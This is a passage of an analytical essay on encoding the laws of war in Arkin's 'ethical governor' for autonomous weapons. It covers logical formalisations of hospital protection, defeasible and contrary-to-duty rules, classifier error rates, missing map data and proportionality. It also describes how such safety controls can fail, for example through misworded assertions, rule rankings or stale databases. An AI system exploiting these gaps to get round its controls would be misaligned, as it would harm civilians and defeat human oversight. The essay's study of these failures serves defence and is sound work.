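| Misuse, no warning | True | False | False | Blocks | Blocks |
| Misuse that stopped after a warning | True | True | False | Blocks | Blocks |
| Misuse, warning unheeded | True | True | True | Blocks | Does not block |

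The two rules differ only in the last case, and even there the aircraft needs an obligating constraint before it may attack. The constraints for convoys, musters and tanks do not cover a mortar on a roof. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for autonomous systems, notes that the law also requires discrimination, proportionality and precautions for each attack. The patients in the wards below the mortar keep their own protection, since they have done nothing to lose it.

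The formula is also unsafe if the area contains two hospitals. M, W and U don't specify a building, so a warning that the enemy ignored at one hospital could lift the protection of the other. First-order logic avoids this by tying every fact to the same building b:

∃b [Hospital(b) ∧ Hit(b) ∧ ¬(Misused(b) ∧ Warned(b) ∧ Unheeded(b))].

This blocks the attack if it would hit even one hospital that has kept its protection.

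### The evidence an exception needs

To apply the flat rule, the aircraft must determine where the hospitals are and what its weapon would hit. A map and some geometry are usually enough.

M is much harder to establish. Under Article 19, a hospital does not commit a harmful act by treating wounded soldiers or by holding small arms that staff have taken from them and not yet handed in. Additional Protocol I also lets the staff of civilian medical units carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A camera image of uniformed men and a stack of rifles by the door is therefore not enough to determine whether anyone is misusing the hospital.

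The other two facts depend on people the aircraft may not be able to see. A warning is of little use unless it reaches somebody who can remove the mortar or move the patients. A reasonable time depends on how many patients there are and how many can walk. Someone must also look again after the deadline, since the mortar crew may have left.

If the software judges each of M, W and U correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). Some errors only make the aircraft hold its fire. The dangerous errors are those where the software judges a false assertion to be true, and the table shows how many of these would remove each hospital's protection. It would take three for a hospital that nobody has misused or warned, but only one for a hospital where the fighters obeyed the warning and left.

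The governor treats missing assertions as false, so the hospital stays protected if the evidence generator produces nothing about M, W or U. But this depends on how the programmer words the assertion. If the programmer replaced M with its opposite, "the hospital is used only for medical purposes", and made the prohibition depend on that, a hospital would lose its protection if the evidence generator produced nothing about it.

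The clause for emergencies on the Desert Storm card contains the same trap. Let N mean that there is no time for a warning. The prohibition's condition is then

H ∧ ¬[M ∧ ((W ∧ U) ∨ N)],

and missing evidence about N leaves the need for a warning in place. A programmer who followed the card's wording would more naturally write S, for "the tactical situation permits a warning", and put ¬S where N stands. If the evidence generator then failed to produce S, the software would conclude that no warning was needed. Even the safer version has a cost, because a misused hospital that nobody has warned is now one mistake away from attack instead of two.

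A flat rule against firing at hospitals needs no exceptions, and following it never makes the aircraft break the law, because nobody has a legal duty to attack a hospital that has lost its protection. But an enemy who discovers that the aircraft never fires at hospitals has a reason to put mortars on them, and soldiers within range of those mortars may die.

For most missions it is still better to give the machine the flat rule and leave the exception to a human commander. The law normally makes the attacker wait for a deadline to pass, so there is usually time to ask the commander. This arrangement works less well in an emergency, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, a military system may have to act without communications or faster than a commander can intervene. An aircraft with the flat rule will then hold its fire while the mortar keeps shooting.

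### Rules that yield to stronger rules

Lawyers usually state a general rule and its exception separately, and expect the reader to know that the exception prevails. Defeasible logic works the same way. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule applies and leads to a conflicting conclusion.

Guido Governatori, a computer scientist, and his colleagues have combined this idea with deontic operators to produce defeasible deontic logic, which they designed for legal reasoning. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode "robot laws". A set of laws in this logic consists of facts, rules, and a priority relation, written >, that specifies which of two conflicting rules is stronger. Rules can be strict or defeasible. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows when its conditions are true, so a strict rule would suit the ban on poisoned weapons,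 which has no exceptions.

With a for "the aircraft attacks", and with O for obligatory and P for permitted, the hospital rule and its exception become

r₁: H ⇒_O ¬a

r₂: H, M, W, U ⇒_P a

r₂ > r₁.

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule. Rule r₁ makes it obligatory not to attack if the attack would hit a hospital, and r₂ permits the attack if the enemy has misused the hospital and ignored a warning. If either of r₂'s conditions is missing, only r₁ applies and the attack is forbidden. If both are met, both rules apply, and r₂ prevails because it is stronger.

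If the programmer forgot the third line, neither rule would defeat the other. Governatori's logic draws neither conclusion in such cases, so the program could derive neither a duty to refrain nor a permission to attack. The surrounding software would then determine what the aircraft did. Under default denial it would hold its fire, but if the software allowed everything it couldn't prove to be forbidden, the attack would go ahead.

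The philosopher John Horty developed a related theory in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), in which a default rule gives a reason for acting and a stronger reason can defeat it. His theory also allows one reason to remove another from consideration without outweighing it. Suppose the aircraft has a report of mortar fire from the roof, and then receives information that its acoustic sensor misclassifies construction work as mortars. The report should no longer count, even though the new information is no evidence that the roof is empty. The governor has no equivalent for its rules, so they will go on using the report unless the perception system withdraws it.

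### Ranked rules compared with two fixed sets

For any single attack, the governor's two sets can produce every verdict that ranked rules can. The formula with the exception written into it gives the same result as the pair r₁ and r₂ in all four cases in the table. Since the list of assertions is finite, a programmer could in principle write one enormous obligating constraint listing every situation in which the aircraft may fire.

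Ranked rules are a more natural way to write the law. If lawyers later decide that a hospital regains its protection when the fighters leave, a programmer can add a third rule and rank it above r₂ without changing the other two. The specification by Arkin and colleagues partly allows for this, as a constraint's logical form can come from either propositional or deontic logic. However, the constraint record has no field for a rule's rank.

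Ranked rules can also make a decision easier to explain. If the governor attacks the hospital under the formula with the exception, its log records only that the prohibition was false. With ranked rules, the log can record that r₁ applied, that r₂ defeated it, and which four facts made r₂ apply. An investigator would then know to ask who gave the warning and when.

The two fixed sets are safer when somebody makes a mistake. Adding an obligating constraint to the governor can never lift a prohibition, even if the constraint is badly written. Defeasible logic is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can remove a conclusion, so one new high-ranking permission can allow attacks that a prohibition had blocked. The most harmful ranking mistake would be to put a mission order above a rule protecting hospitals. The governor has no ranking to edit, so its staff can't make that mistake.

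A reasonable compromise would be to draft the rules in order of priority and convert them into fixed conditions before the mission. Lawyers could then check the original wording, while the aircraft would carry only conditions that people had tested on cases like those in the table.

### Duties after a wrongful attack

Exceptions define when an attack on a hospital isn't wrong. What should happen after a wrongful attack is a separate problem. Philosophers use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that applies because someone has broken another.

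To express such a duty, a logic must allow for rules being broken. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) shows why the logic of necessity, which engineers often use to verify machines, does not. In that logic, whatever is necessarily true is true. If "the car ought to change lanes" meant "the car necessarily changes lanes", it would follow that the car changes lanes. A car that stayed in its lane would then produce a contradiction. Every conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the logic could not single out what the car should do next.

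Standard deontic logic doesn't have this fault, since an obligatory action need not happen. But in 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found that it still mishandles duties that follow a violation. His example has four statements, with g for "the man goes to help his neighbours" and t for "he tells them that he is coming":

1. He ought to go: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
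3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O(¬t).
4. He doesn't go: ¬g.

The statements make sense together, but they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Lines 1 and 2 imply O(t), that he ought to tell them, because he tells them in every situation where he goes and does what going requires. Lines 3 and 4 imply O(¬t), that he ought not to tell them.

Rewriting line 2 as g → O(t) removes the contradiction, but line 2 then adds nothing to the other lines. An ordinary "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false. Since he doesn't go, "if he goes, he ought to bring an elephant" would also be true.

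Suppose an aircraft has fired on two trucks that turn out to be ambulances. It ought not to have attacked them, and if it hadn't, it ought not to have called a rescue team, because rescuers are scarce and the road is dangerous. But it did attack, so it ought to call the team. This case has the same structure as Chisholm's example, and standard deontic logic would require the aircraft both to call the rescue team and not to call it.

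One solution is to attach each duty to its circumstances. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use one of Horty's logics, which has an operator for what an agent ought to ensure under a given condition. In simpler notation, O(r | a) means that the aircraft ought to call for rescue if it has attacked, and O(¬r | ¬a) means that it ought not to call if it hasn't. These duties don't conflict because they apply under different conditions, and the original duty not to attack still counts as broken if the aircraft attacks.

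In Horty's logic, an agent ensures something only if its action guarantees it, whatever anyone else does. An aircraft with a working radio may be able to guarantee that it sends the position of the wreck, but not that a rescue team arrives. A rule requiring the aircraft to "ensure that survivors receive treatment" would give it a duty it couldn't meet, and people would still have to arrange the rescue.

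Duties can also carry over to a later time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow. If he doesn't go today, he ought to go tomorrow. Similarly, if the aircraft must report the wreck either now or when it next has contact with its base, jamming only postpones the duty.

Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, a legal theorist, put the duties in a chain instead. With ⊗ read as "failing that", a chain for the ambulances could be

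¬a ⊗ r ⊗ m,

where m means marking the wreck's position for others to find. The aircraft must not attack; failing that, it must call for rescue; failing that, it must mark the position. This is easy to read, but an engineer mustn't let a planner treat the chain as a list of prices. Calling a rescue team after an attack doesn't make the attack acceptable, so the planner should never choose a later step in the chain while it can still comply with an earlier one.

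The governor has nowhere to store these duties. It also has difficulty detecting that it has permitted a wrongful attack, because if its evidence was wrong, its record will show a lawful strike on enemy trucks. It would need new evidence after the explosion and a rule for using it to correct the record.

Another part of Arkin's architecture does respond to bad outcomes. In his final report to the Army, Arkin lists emotion-like functions that adapt the robot's behaviour after unethical action. He and Patrick Ulam developed this idea into the "ethical adaptor", which tracks a number they call guilt. The number rises when an attack does more damage than the governor predicted, and at set levels the software disables some of the weapons. This is a kind of contrary-to-duty rule, though it does nothing for the people in the ambulances. It is sensible because a system that has just misjudged an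 attack is likely to misjudge the next.

### Whether the rules are consistent

Arkin didn't expect the governor to need an elaborate way to resolve conflicts between rules. He argued that people design the laws of war and the rules of engagement to be consistent, so a robot that follows them should seldom face contradictory instructions. Military practice gives this some support. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992, republished 2022), the department's chief legal office advised on both the law of war and the rules of engagement in that war. Lawyers who handle both sets of rules have a good chance of spotting an order that the law forbids.

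Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist who has studied how professional engineers reason about ethics, found that abstract rules often conflict in specific cases. In one of his examples, a landlord's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect an apartment building. The engineer finds structural defects that could kill the tenants, and the lawyer tells him to keep them confidential because of a lawsuit. The engineers' code of ethics requires him both to protect public safety and to keep his client's secrets. McLaren's program SIROCCO retrieves similar past cases and the relevant parts of the code of ethics, and leaves the decision to a person.

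Arkin and McLaren can both be right, because rules can be consistent as written and still conflict in use. The rules about convoys and cultural property, for example, conflict only when a convoy stops beside a church. Whether they conflict therefore depends partly on where convoys stop, which drafting cannot control. Engineering codes may well be vaguer than rules of engagement, which would make conflicts more frequent among engineers, but they could still occur in war.

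A consistent set of rules can also have unwelcome consequences. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, which oblige a car to avoid aggressive driving and permit it to drive assertively. They found that the rules allow a car to help cause an accident. This result involves no contradiction, and the people who wrote the rules had presumably read them many times. A weapon's prohibitions could have consequences just as unwelcome.

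The governor can reach a verdict even when its rules are inconsistent, so it depends less on Arkin's assumption than one might expect. Its prohibitions can never conflict with one another, because an aircraft that holds its fire complies with all of them. When a prohibition conflicts with an obligating constraint, the prohibition takes precedence. However, inconsistent rules can still produce a verdict that nobody intended. If several headquarters each add a no-fire area, the areas together may cover the whole kill zone, leaving the aircraft unable to fire for its entire mission.

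Software can find many conflicts between rules before take-off by listing every case where the conditions for a prohibition and an obligating constraint could both be true. The staff could then decide whether each overlap is deliberate. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a military system may operate alongside those of allied forces. This makes checking harder, because each ally's rules may be consistent on their own but still stop its aircraft from making an attack that another ally's aircraft depends on.

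### Conflicts between two obligations

The governor doesn't rank its obligating constraints. If an aircraft has one bomb and could use it on either a convoy or a group of tanks, the target is whichever one the controller proposes first, just as it would be with two convoys.

Horty discusses the same problem with a gentler example, in which someone has promised to have a private dinner tonight with each of two twins. One answer is that he ought to dine with the first twin and ought to dine with the second, though he can't do both. The other is that he ought only to dine with one or the other. The second answer is a better instruction for a machine because the machine can carry it out, but it leaves out that someone will be let down. That matters if soldiers on the ground are expecting an aircraft to deal with the tanks. A good system would attack one target and report that it had left the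 other.

The staff could instead rank the obligating constraints, but the ranking needs a number separate from each target's military necessity score. If the same score set both priority and the limit on civilian harm, an officer who raised the tanks from 2 to 5 merely to put them ahead of the convoy would also raise that limit from low to high.

Even a separate number may not settle the choice if others are also acting. In the logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use, one action beats another only if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least some cases. Suppose an allied helicopter is heading for either the tanks or the convoy, and the aircraft doesn't know which. It is better for the aircraft to attack whichever target the helicopter doesn't. Neither action beats the other, so the logic doesn't require either attack in particular. The aircraft could radio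 the helicopter and ask, but the governor has no rule requiring it to.

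## What true-or-false rules cannot settle

Even if the rules are consistent and complete, the governor applies them to assertions about the world, which can be false, missing, or dependent on a word that competent people interpret differently.

### Mistaken identity

The governor treats an identification as fact once its certainty λ reaches the threshold τ. Arkin and colleagues expected future machines to supply a reliable λ, partly because networked forces would collect data from more vantage points than any person could process.

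A classifier that is right 95% of the time sounds reliable, but its value depends on who is in front of the camera. Suppose there are 1,000 people in a town, of whom 50 are combatants. The classifier recognises 95% of the combatants and mistakes 5% of the civilians for combatants. On average it correctly identifies 47.5 combatants (0.95 × 50) and wrongly identifies 47.5 civilians (0.05 × 950). Half the people it classifies as combatants are therefore civilians. With the same classifier in other places, the results are:

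| Combatants among 1,000 people | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Civilians among those identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 91% |

In the town with 50 combatants, the classifier could mistake only about one civilian in 380 for a combatant if civilians were to make up 5% of the people it flags.

Arkin's best reply is that he would use these weapons only in intense fighting between states, where most people in view are soldiers. The top row of the table then applies. But the proportion of soldiers can change during a mission, for example if they retreat and residents return, while the threshold τ stays the same. The problem disappears if λ is a true probability that takes the local proportion of combatants into account, but somebody then has to estimate that proportion.

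A second look can help a great deal. If the software requires two positive identifications and their errors are independent, it identifies about 45 combatants and 2.4 civilians in the town, so only 5% of those identified are civilians. But the programmer must be careful about how the looks combine, because if the aircraft keeps circling until any one look passes the threshold, each civilian has a 64% chance of being misidentified at least once in 20 looks (1 − 0.95²⁰).

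The errors may not be independent either. A man carrying a shovel looks much the same on every pass, and a network may have learned to recognise something other than the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to distinguish 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, a network given only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, still identified the model correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

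This shortcut fails when the scenery changes. A network trained on two simple scenes was right on 96.8% of other images from those scenes, but on only 22.8% of images from a factory, a town and woodland. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images with most of the background removed, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had contributed to the errors. A network trained on a large collection of radar images did no better in the new scenes.

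The viewing angle also mattered. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees higher or lower than the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. An aircraft that changes height to see a vehicle better could therefore identify it less accurately. Shaya also left out training images at the test angle for some vehicles but included them for most of the others. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the vehicles without such images fell to 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had them, because the network mostly misidentified those vehicles as models it had been trained on at that angle. If an army collects thousands of pictures of enemy trucks and very few of ambulances, its software might similarly mistake ambulances for enemy trucks.

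Identifying the exact model of a car is harder than telling a tank from a car, so these percentages do not predict how often a weapon would choose the wrong target. But they show that a high score on familiar scenes is a poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on vehicles in 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The best detector reached an average precision of nearly 30%, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. The detectors had been trained on civilian images, and the researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial. The study also put tanks and family cars in a single "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could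 tell them apart.

Camouflage makes recognition harder. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of 303 photographs of camouflaged military vehicles, most of which are still clearly visible, though the camouflage hides the details that distinguish similar types. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Mistaking an allied tank for an enemy one is a worse error than missing a tank, and avoiding it requires telling similar types apart.

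None of this work tested whether software can tell a soldier from a civilian. When the target is a person, the assertion TargetDiscriminated depends on that ability.

### A hospital that nobody put on the map

If a clinic has moved into an empty warehouse and no map shows it, the evidence generator produces no assertion about a hospital. Arkin's group did not specify what the constraint interpreter does with a missing assertion, and there are two plausible readings.

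On one reading, a missing assertion counts as false, so the clinic has no protection. This reading is natural for a logic with only two values, and many programs use it.

The other reading is that the interpreter must literally evaluate every prohibition to false before the attack can pass. If it has no value for one of the statements, it cannot complete the evaluation, so the attack fails. Lisp, the language on which the group based the interpreter, allows either behaviour. Searching a list for an item it does not contain returns an empty list, which Lisp treats as false, whereas evaluating a name that has no value causes an error. The clinic's safety could depend on which of these the programmer used.

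A better solution is to make "unknown" a third value. The American logician Stephen Kleene worked out suitable rules in the 1930s. The negation of an unknown statement is unknown. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and unknown otherwise. The governor would then permit an attack only if every active prohibition is definitely false and at least one active obligating constraint is definitely true.

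| What the evidence generator reports | If missing counts as false | If missing counts as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital is in the danger area | Blocks | Blocks |
| A survey found no hospital there | Does not block | Does not block |
| Nothing about hospitals | Does not block | Blocks |

With a third value, the programmer's choice between writing "the hospital is misused" and "the hospital is used only for medical purposes" also matters less. If the evidence generator produces neither, both are unknown, and so are their negations. An exception that depends on either one then leaves the prohibition's condition unknown, which blocks the attack.

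The same scheme can use a doubtful identification. The staff could set two thresholds for hospitals, so that the statement counts as true above the upper one, false below the lower one, and unknown in between.

If every unknown blocks firing, the aircraft might hardly ever fire. Suppose there are 200 prohibitions, and for each one the software has an independent 99% chance of determining whether it applies. It can then determine this for all 200 only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). A frustrated commander would probably ask for the unknowns to count as false again. A better rule would allow this only for specified kinds of object in recently surveyed areas, because a hospital's absence from a map is good evidence that there is no hospital only if someone has surveyed the area carefully.

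Three values help only if the system can detect when it lacks information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Iran war, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, but the strike shows how evidence can be missing when a target is chosen. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

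The database still classified the building as a naval facility. Software that read it would have found a definite answer, so the "unknown" value would not have blocked the attack. The repair therefore also has to include expiry dates, after which an old entry reverts to unknown until somebody checks it again. The staff would have to decide how long each kind of entry lasts, since a month might be too long for a field hospital in a tent and needlessly short for a cathedral.

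### Words that need interpretation

People can also agree on all the physical facts and still dispute whether some words in the rules apply. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said such words have an "open texture". In his best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Someone has to decide, usually by considering what the rule is for.

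Arkin acknowledges in his chapter for UNODA that the conditions of ethical rules are imprecise and can mean different things in different contexts, and that it may be unclear how to carry out a rule even when it plainly applies.

Surrender is an example. Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It does not list the gestures that count. The US Defense Department admitted in its 1992 report on the Gulf War that the law does not define precisely when a surrender takes effect. The report described Iraqi tanks that entered the town of Khafji with their turrets reversed, which some people took for surrender. The tanks turned their guns forward when the fighting started. The department did not consider this treachery, because a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of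 surrender. Even a perfect measurement of each turret's angle would not have shown whether the crew was surrendering.

Direct participation in hostilities is another. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause a sufficient degree of harm, has a direct causal link to that harm, and is meant to support one side against another. On this view, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The two trucks may look identical from the air, but they differ in where the ammunition is going and what will happen there.

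Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that no definition of a civilian is precise enough to put into computer code. He added that even a precise definition would not be enough, because applying it takes common sense and an understanding of what people intend. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who also campaigns against these weapons, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that applying the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, requires interpretation. He also thought that the law requires a human to make the judgement, however well a machine might imitate it.

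Campaigners still object that autonomous weapons cannot recognise surrender. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that this is because algorithms perceive "patterns, not context". The objection is too strong if it means software can never recognise a white flag or raised hands. It is more plausible as a doubt about unusual cases, such as a soldier who drops his rifle but keeps running towards his own lines.

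Designers can avoid some of these disputes by making the prohibitions broader than the law. An aircraft could hold fire if it detects a white flag, raised hands, a person without a weapon, a person lying still or a reversed turret. It would spare many soldiers it could lawfully attack, and some of them would exploit this, but nobody would have to define surrender exactly. The staff can avoid the question of whether civilians are directly participating in hostilities by writing no obligating constraint that calls for attacks on civilians. A weapon that may attack only tanks does not have to determine what a truck driver is doing. Arkin's preference for a bare minimum of obligating constraints is a good answer to Sharkey for weapons of this kind, though it rules out many missions that armies would want.

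### Whether a computer can judge proportionality

Proportionality is harder to avoid, because civilians may be close to any target. Sharkey divides it into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least collateral damage, and a hard one, deciding whether the attack is worth the damage that remains. The governor's search over weapons and release positions is meant to solve the easy problem. A person has to solve the hard one in advance, by scoring the target's military necessity and filling in the table of permitted collateral damage.

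Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference that proportionality requires. Lawyers have disagreed about whether one ever could:

- In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It proposed to judge such decisions by the standard of a "reasonable military commander".
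- Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), pointed out that armed forces already use systematic procedures to estimate collateral damage. They thought that people could set conservative limits on civilian harm for each type of target, and that a weapon could apply them.
- Marco Sassòli, a Swiss professor of international law, argued in 2014 that military advantage depends on the commander's plans and on what is happening elsewhere, so a machine would need constant updates about both.

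Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal is close to what the prototype did, and Sassòli identifies its main weakness. Suppose the staff give a convoy a necessity of 4 at dawn because it is carrying fuel to an enemy offensive. If the offensive collapses at noon, the fuel matters much less, but the aircraft will keep allowing medium collateral damage until somebody changes the number. The committee raises a more fundamental problem. Even with perfect information, two reasonable people could put different numbers in the table, in which case there is no correct number for an engineer to find.

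A commander and a machine both have to decide yes or no on a strike, so that requirement doesn't explain the problem, though critics sometimes blame it. The commander can draw the line after he has seen the case, and can change his mind about what matters, while the people who fill in the table have to draw it beforehand for every convoy the aircraft might meet.

Arkin replies to all these objections that the standard should be human performance, and that people also misread surrenders and misjudge proportionality. This is a strong argument about outcomes, and rejecting a safer weapon because it is imperfect would be foolish. But it does not address Asaro's view that the law requires a human judgement, not just a good result.

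The software's judgment about whether harm to civilians is excessive is also difficult to test. Investigators can often find out afterwards whether a dead man was a soldier, but they can't look up whether twelve civilian deaths were too many. A researcher could ask a hundred commanders about the same imaginary strike and compare the software's answer with theirs, but this would measure only agreement with commanders, and a human rights lawyer might still think most of them were wrong.

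Evidence from real campaigns partly supports each side. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who blame the people who compiled and reviewed the target lists for Minab. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. That supports Arkin's claim that machines can combine more information than people can. But Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, though this does not prove that AI was the cause. Both cases concern systems that help people choose targets, so neither shows how well a weapon would choose them itself.

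### Lawful steps towards a wrongful result

The governor checks one proposed attack at a time. Arkin noted in his 2007 report that a series of permissible actions might be wrong when taken together, and left the problem to future work.

Suppose a town on an island has three bridges to the mainland, and enemy convoys use all of them. An obligating constraint requires the aircraft to attack bridges the enemy is using. It destroys each bridge at night, when nobody is on it. None of the attacks triggers a prohibition, and the carnage estimate is low each time because it counts only damage and casualties from the explosion. After the third attack, food and ambulances can no longer reach the town.

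Destroying any two of the bridges would have left the town a way out, so there is no particular bridge that the aircraft should have spared, and a prohibition on attacking bridges would be too broad. Whether a strike should be allowed depends on what the aircraft has already done, but the governor's verdict depends only on the assertions about the present. If two different histories produce the same assertions, the governor has to give the same verdict after both.

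Programmers can repair this case by turning the history into an assertion. The evidence generator could check how many bridges are still standing and produce TargetIsLastCrossing, and a new prohibition could block the attack when that assertion is true. The two-set test would not need to change. But somebody has to think of the pattern first, and there are far more patterns than single attacks. With 20 kinds of attack, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three and 3.2 million of five.

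Small harms can also accumulate. Suppose "low collateral damage" means at most one expected civilian death. Forty attacks on small convoys could then be expected to kill 40 civilians in total, although nobody decided that the convoys were worth 40 lives. This may be lawful, because the law applies proportionality to each attack, and several states measure the military advantage over an attack as a whole. A commander would still want to know the total, but Arkin's ethical adaptor would not alert him if all forty attacks went exactly as predicted, because its measure of guilt would stay at zero.

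The staff could give the aircraft a budget for expected civilian deaths and have the governor suppress any attack that would exceed it. If ten aircraft operate together, they need to share one budget, and the software must prevent two of them from using the last of it at the same moment.

A defender of the governor can reply that planning a campaign is the commander's job, and that one aircraft can make only a few attacks in a row. The simulated aircraft carried four missiles and two bombs, so apart from any use of a gun, it could make at most six attacks before someone had to reload it. That person could review what it had done. This reply is reasonable for a single aircraft, but weaker for a swarm or a ground robot with thousands of rounds.

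### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Better cameras, maps and rules could reduce all the difficulties described so far. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) looked for a difficulty that no engineering could remove. They constructed a case with two possible actions, one of which is clearly right. The machine has all the relevant information and nothing happens by chance, yet no algorithm can always identify the right action.

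In the military version of the scenario, self-driving vehicles travel in convoys, and terrorists have altered some of the control software to make convoys crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and read their software. A drone must use deadly force if the software is malicious, and must not if it is harmless.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. The argument is by contradiction:

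1. Suppose there is a checker that always gives the right answer.
2. Use it to write a program K. When K receives the text of a program, it asks the checker whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, K runs for ever. If the answer is no, K stops.
3. Now give K its own text. If K stops, the checker must have answered yes, which makes K run for ever. If K runs for ever, the checker must have answered no, which makes K stop.
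4. Both possibilities are contradictory, so the checker cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues then turn any halting question into a question about an autopilot. For any program B and input y, they construct an autopilot that runs B on y for n steps whenever it receives a message n characters long. If B stops within those steps, the autopilot crashes the convoy. Otherwise it drives on normally. This autopilot always responds promptly, and some message will make it crash the convoy if and only if B eventually stops on y. A drone that could always tell whether an autopilot might cause a crash could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

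The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on the governor. The governor evaluates a finite list of conditions, each made from a finite number of true-or-false statements, which a computer can always finish doing. It does not have to predict what an arbitrary program will do on every possible input. The theorem applies to a weapon that has to judge other software, or to an inspector who must be able to certify any weapon's software whatever its design.

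Even there, the result concerns the worst case. An algorithm may fail on some programs and still give the right answer on nearly all the programs people write. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the difficult cases might be rare and artificial, and explain that it is hard even to define a typical case. They also make no claim about whether a human could do better, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a soldier to a drone for inspecting autopilots.

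Real messages have a maximum length, too. If the autopilot accepts at most 100 bits, the drone could in principle try every message, so the problem is no longer undecidable. But there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such messages, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 80 trillion years.

Default denial changes which mistake the drone makes. Suppose the drone tries one message after another on a copy of the program, and may fire only if one of them produces the command to crash. It will never attack a vehicle whose software is harmless. An unlimited search will eventually find the fatal message if the software is malicious, though perhaps long after the crash, and will never end if the software is harmless. The drone can therefore avoid killing innocent people, but the theorem means that it can't also be certain of stopping every attack.

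Englert and colleagues' remedy is to require the manufacturer to supply a computer-checkable proof that its software meets a specification. An algorithm can always finish checking such a proof. The authorities would reject any software without one, including some that was safe.

Englert and colleagues oppose the development of autonomous weapons and worry that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as a "*provably* unavoidable exception". That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem does not require anyone to give a weapon a task that its software cannot reliably perform, and an out-of-date map is much more likely to cause a wrongful attack than an undecidable problem.

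## What simulations and formal proofs have shown

A weapon that checks rules before firing can attack the wrong target because its software does not follow the rules, or because the rules or the inputs, such as a map, are wrong. Engineers can test whether the software follows its rules, and sometimes prove that it does. They need other evidence to find out whether the rules are right and the inputs are accurate.

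### The Georgia Tech demonstration

Arkin's group tested the governor in a series of situations in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator, and described two in detail. In the cemetery scenario, the governor stopped the weapon from attacking. In the scenario with the hospital and the apartment building, it chose a release position from which the bomb would damage neither.

The demonstration showed that the design can be built, that its parts work together, and that the governor can restrain a controller that proposes to attack every enemy it identifies. Using such a controller is a sensible way to test a safety device.

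But the two scenarios cover only two of the published algorithm's six possible outcomes: a prohibition blocks the attack, or the aircraft attacks. Neither scenario includes an unidentified target, an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded, or an attack with no acceptable weapon and release position. Neither includes a target the aircraft had not been ordered to attack, so neither demonstrates default denial, the most distinctive part of the design. The group may well have run such cases, since it developed more scenarios than it described.

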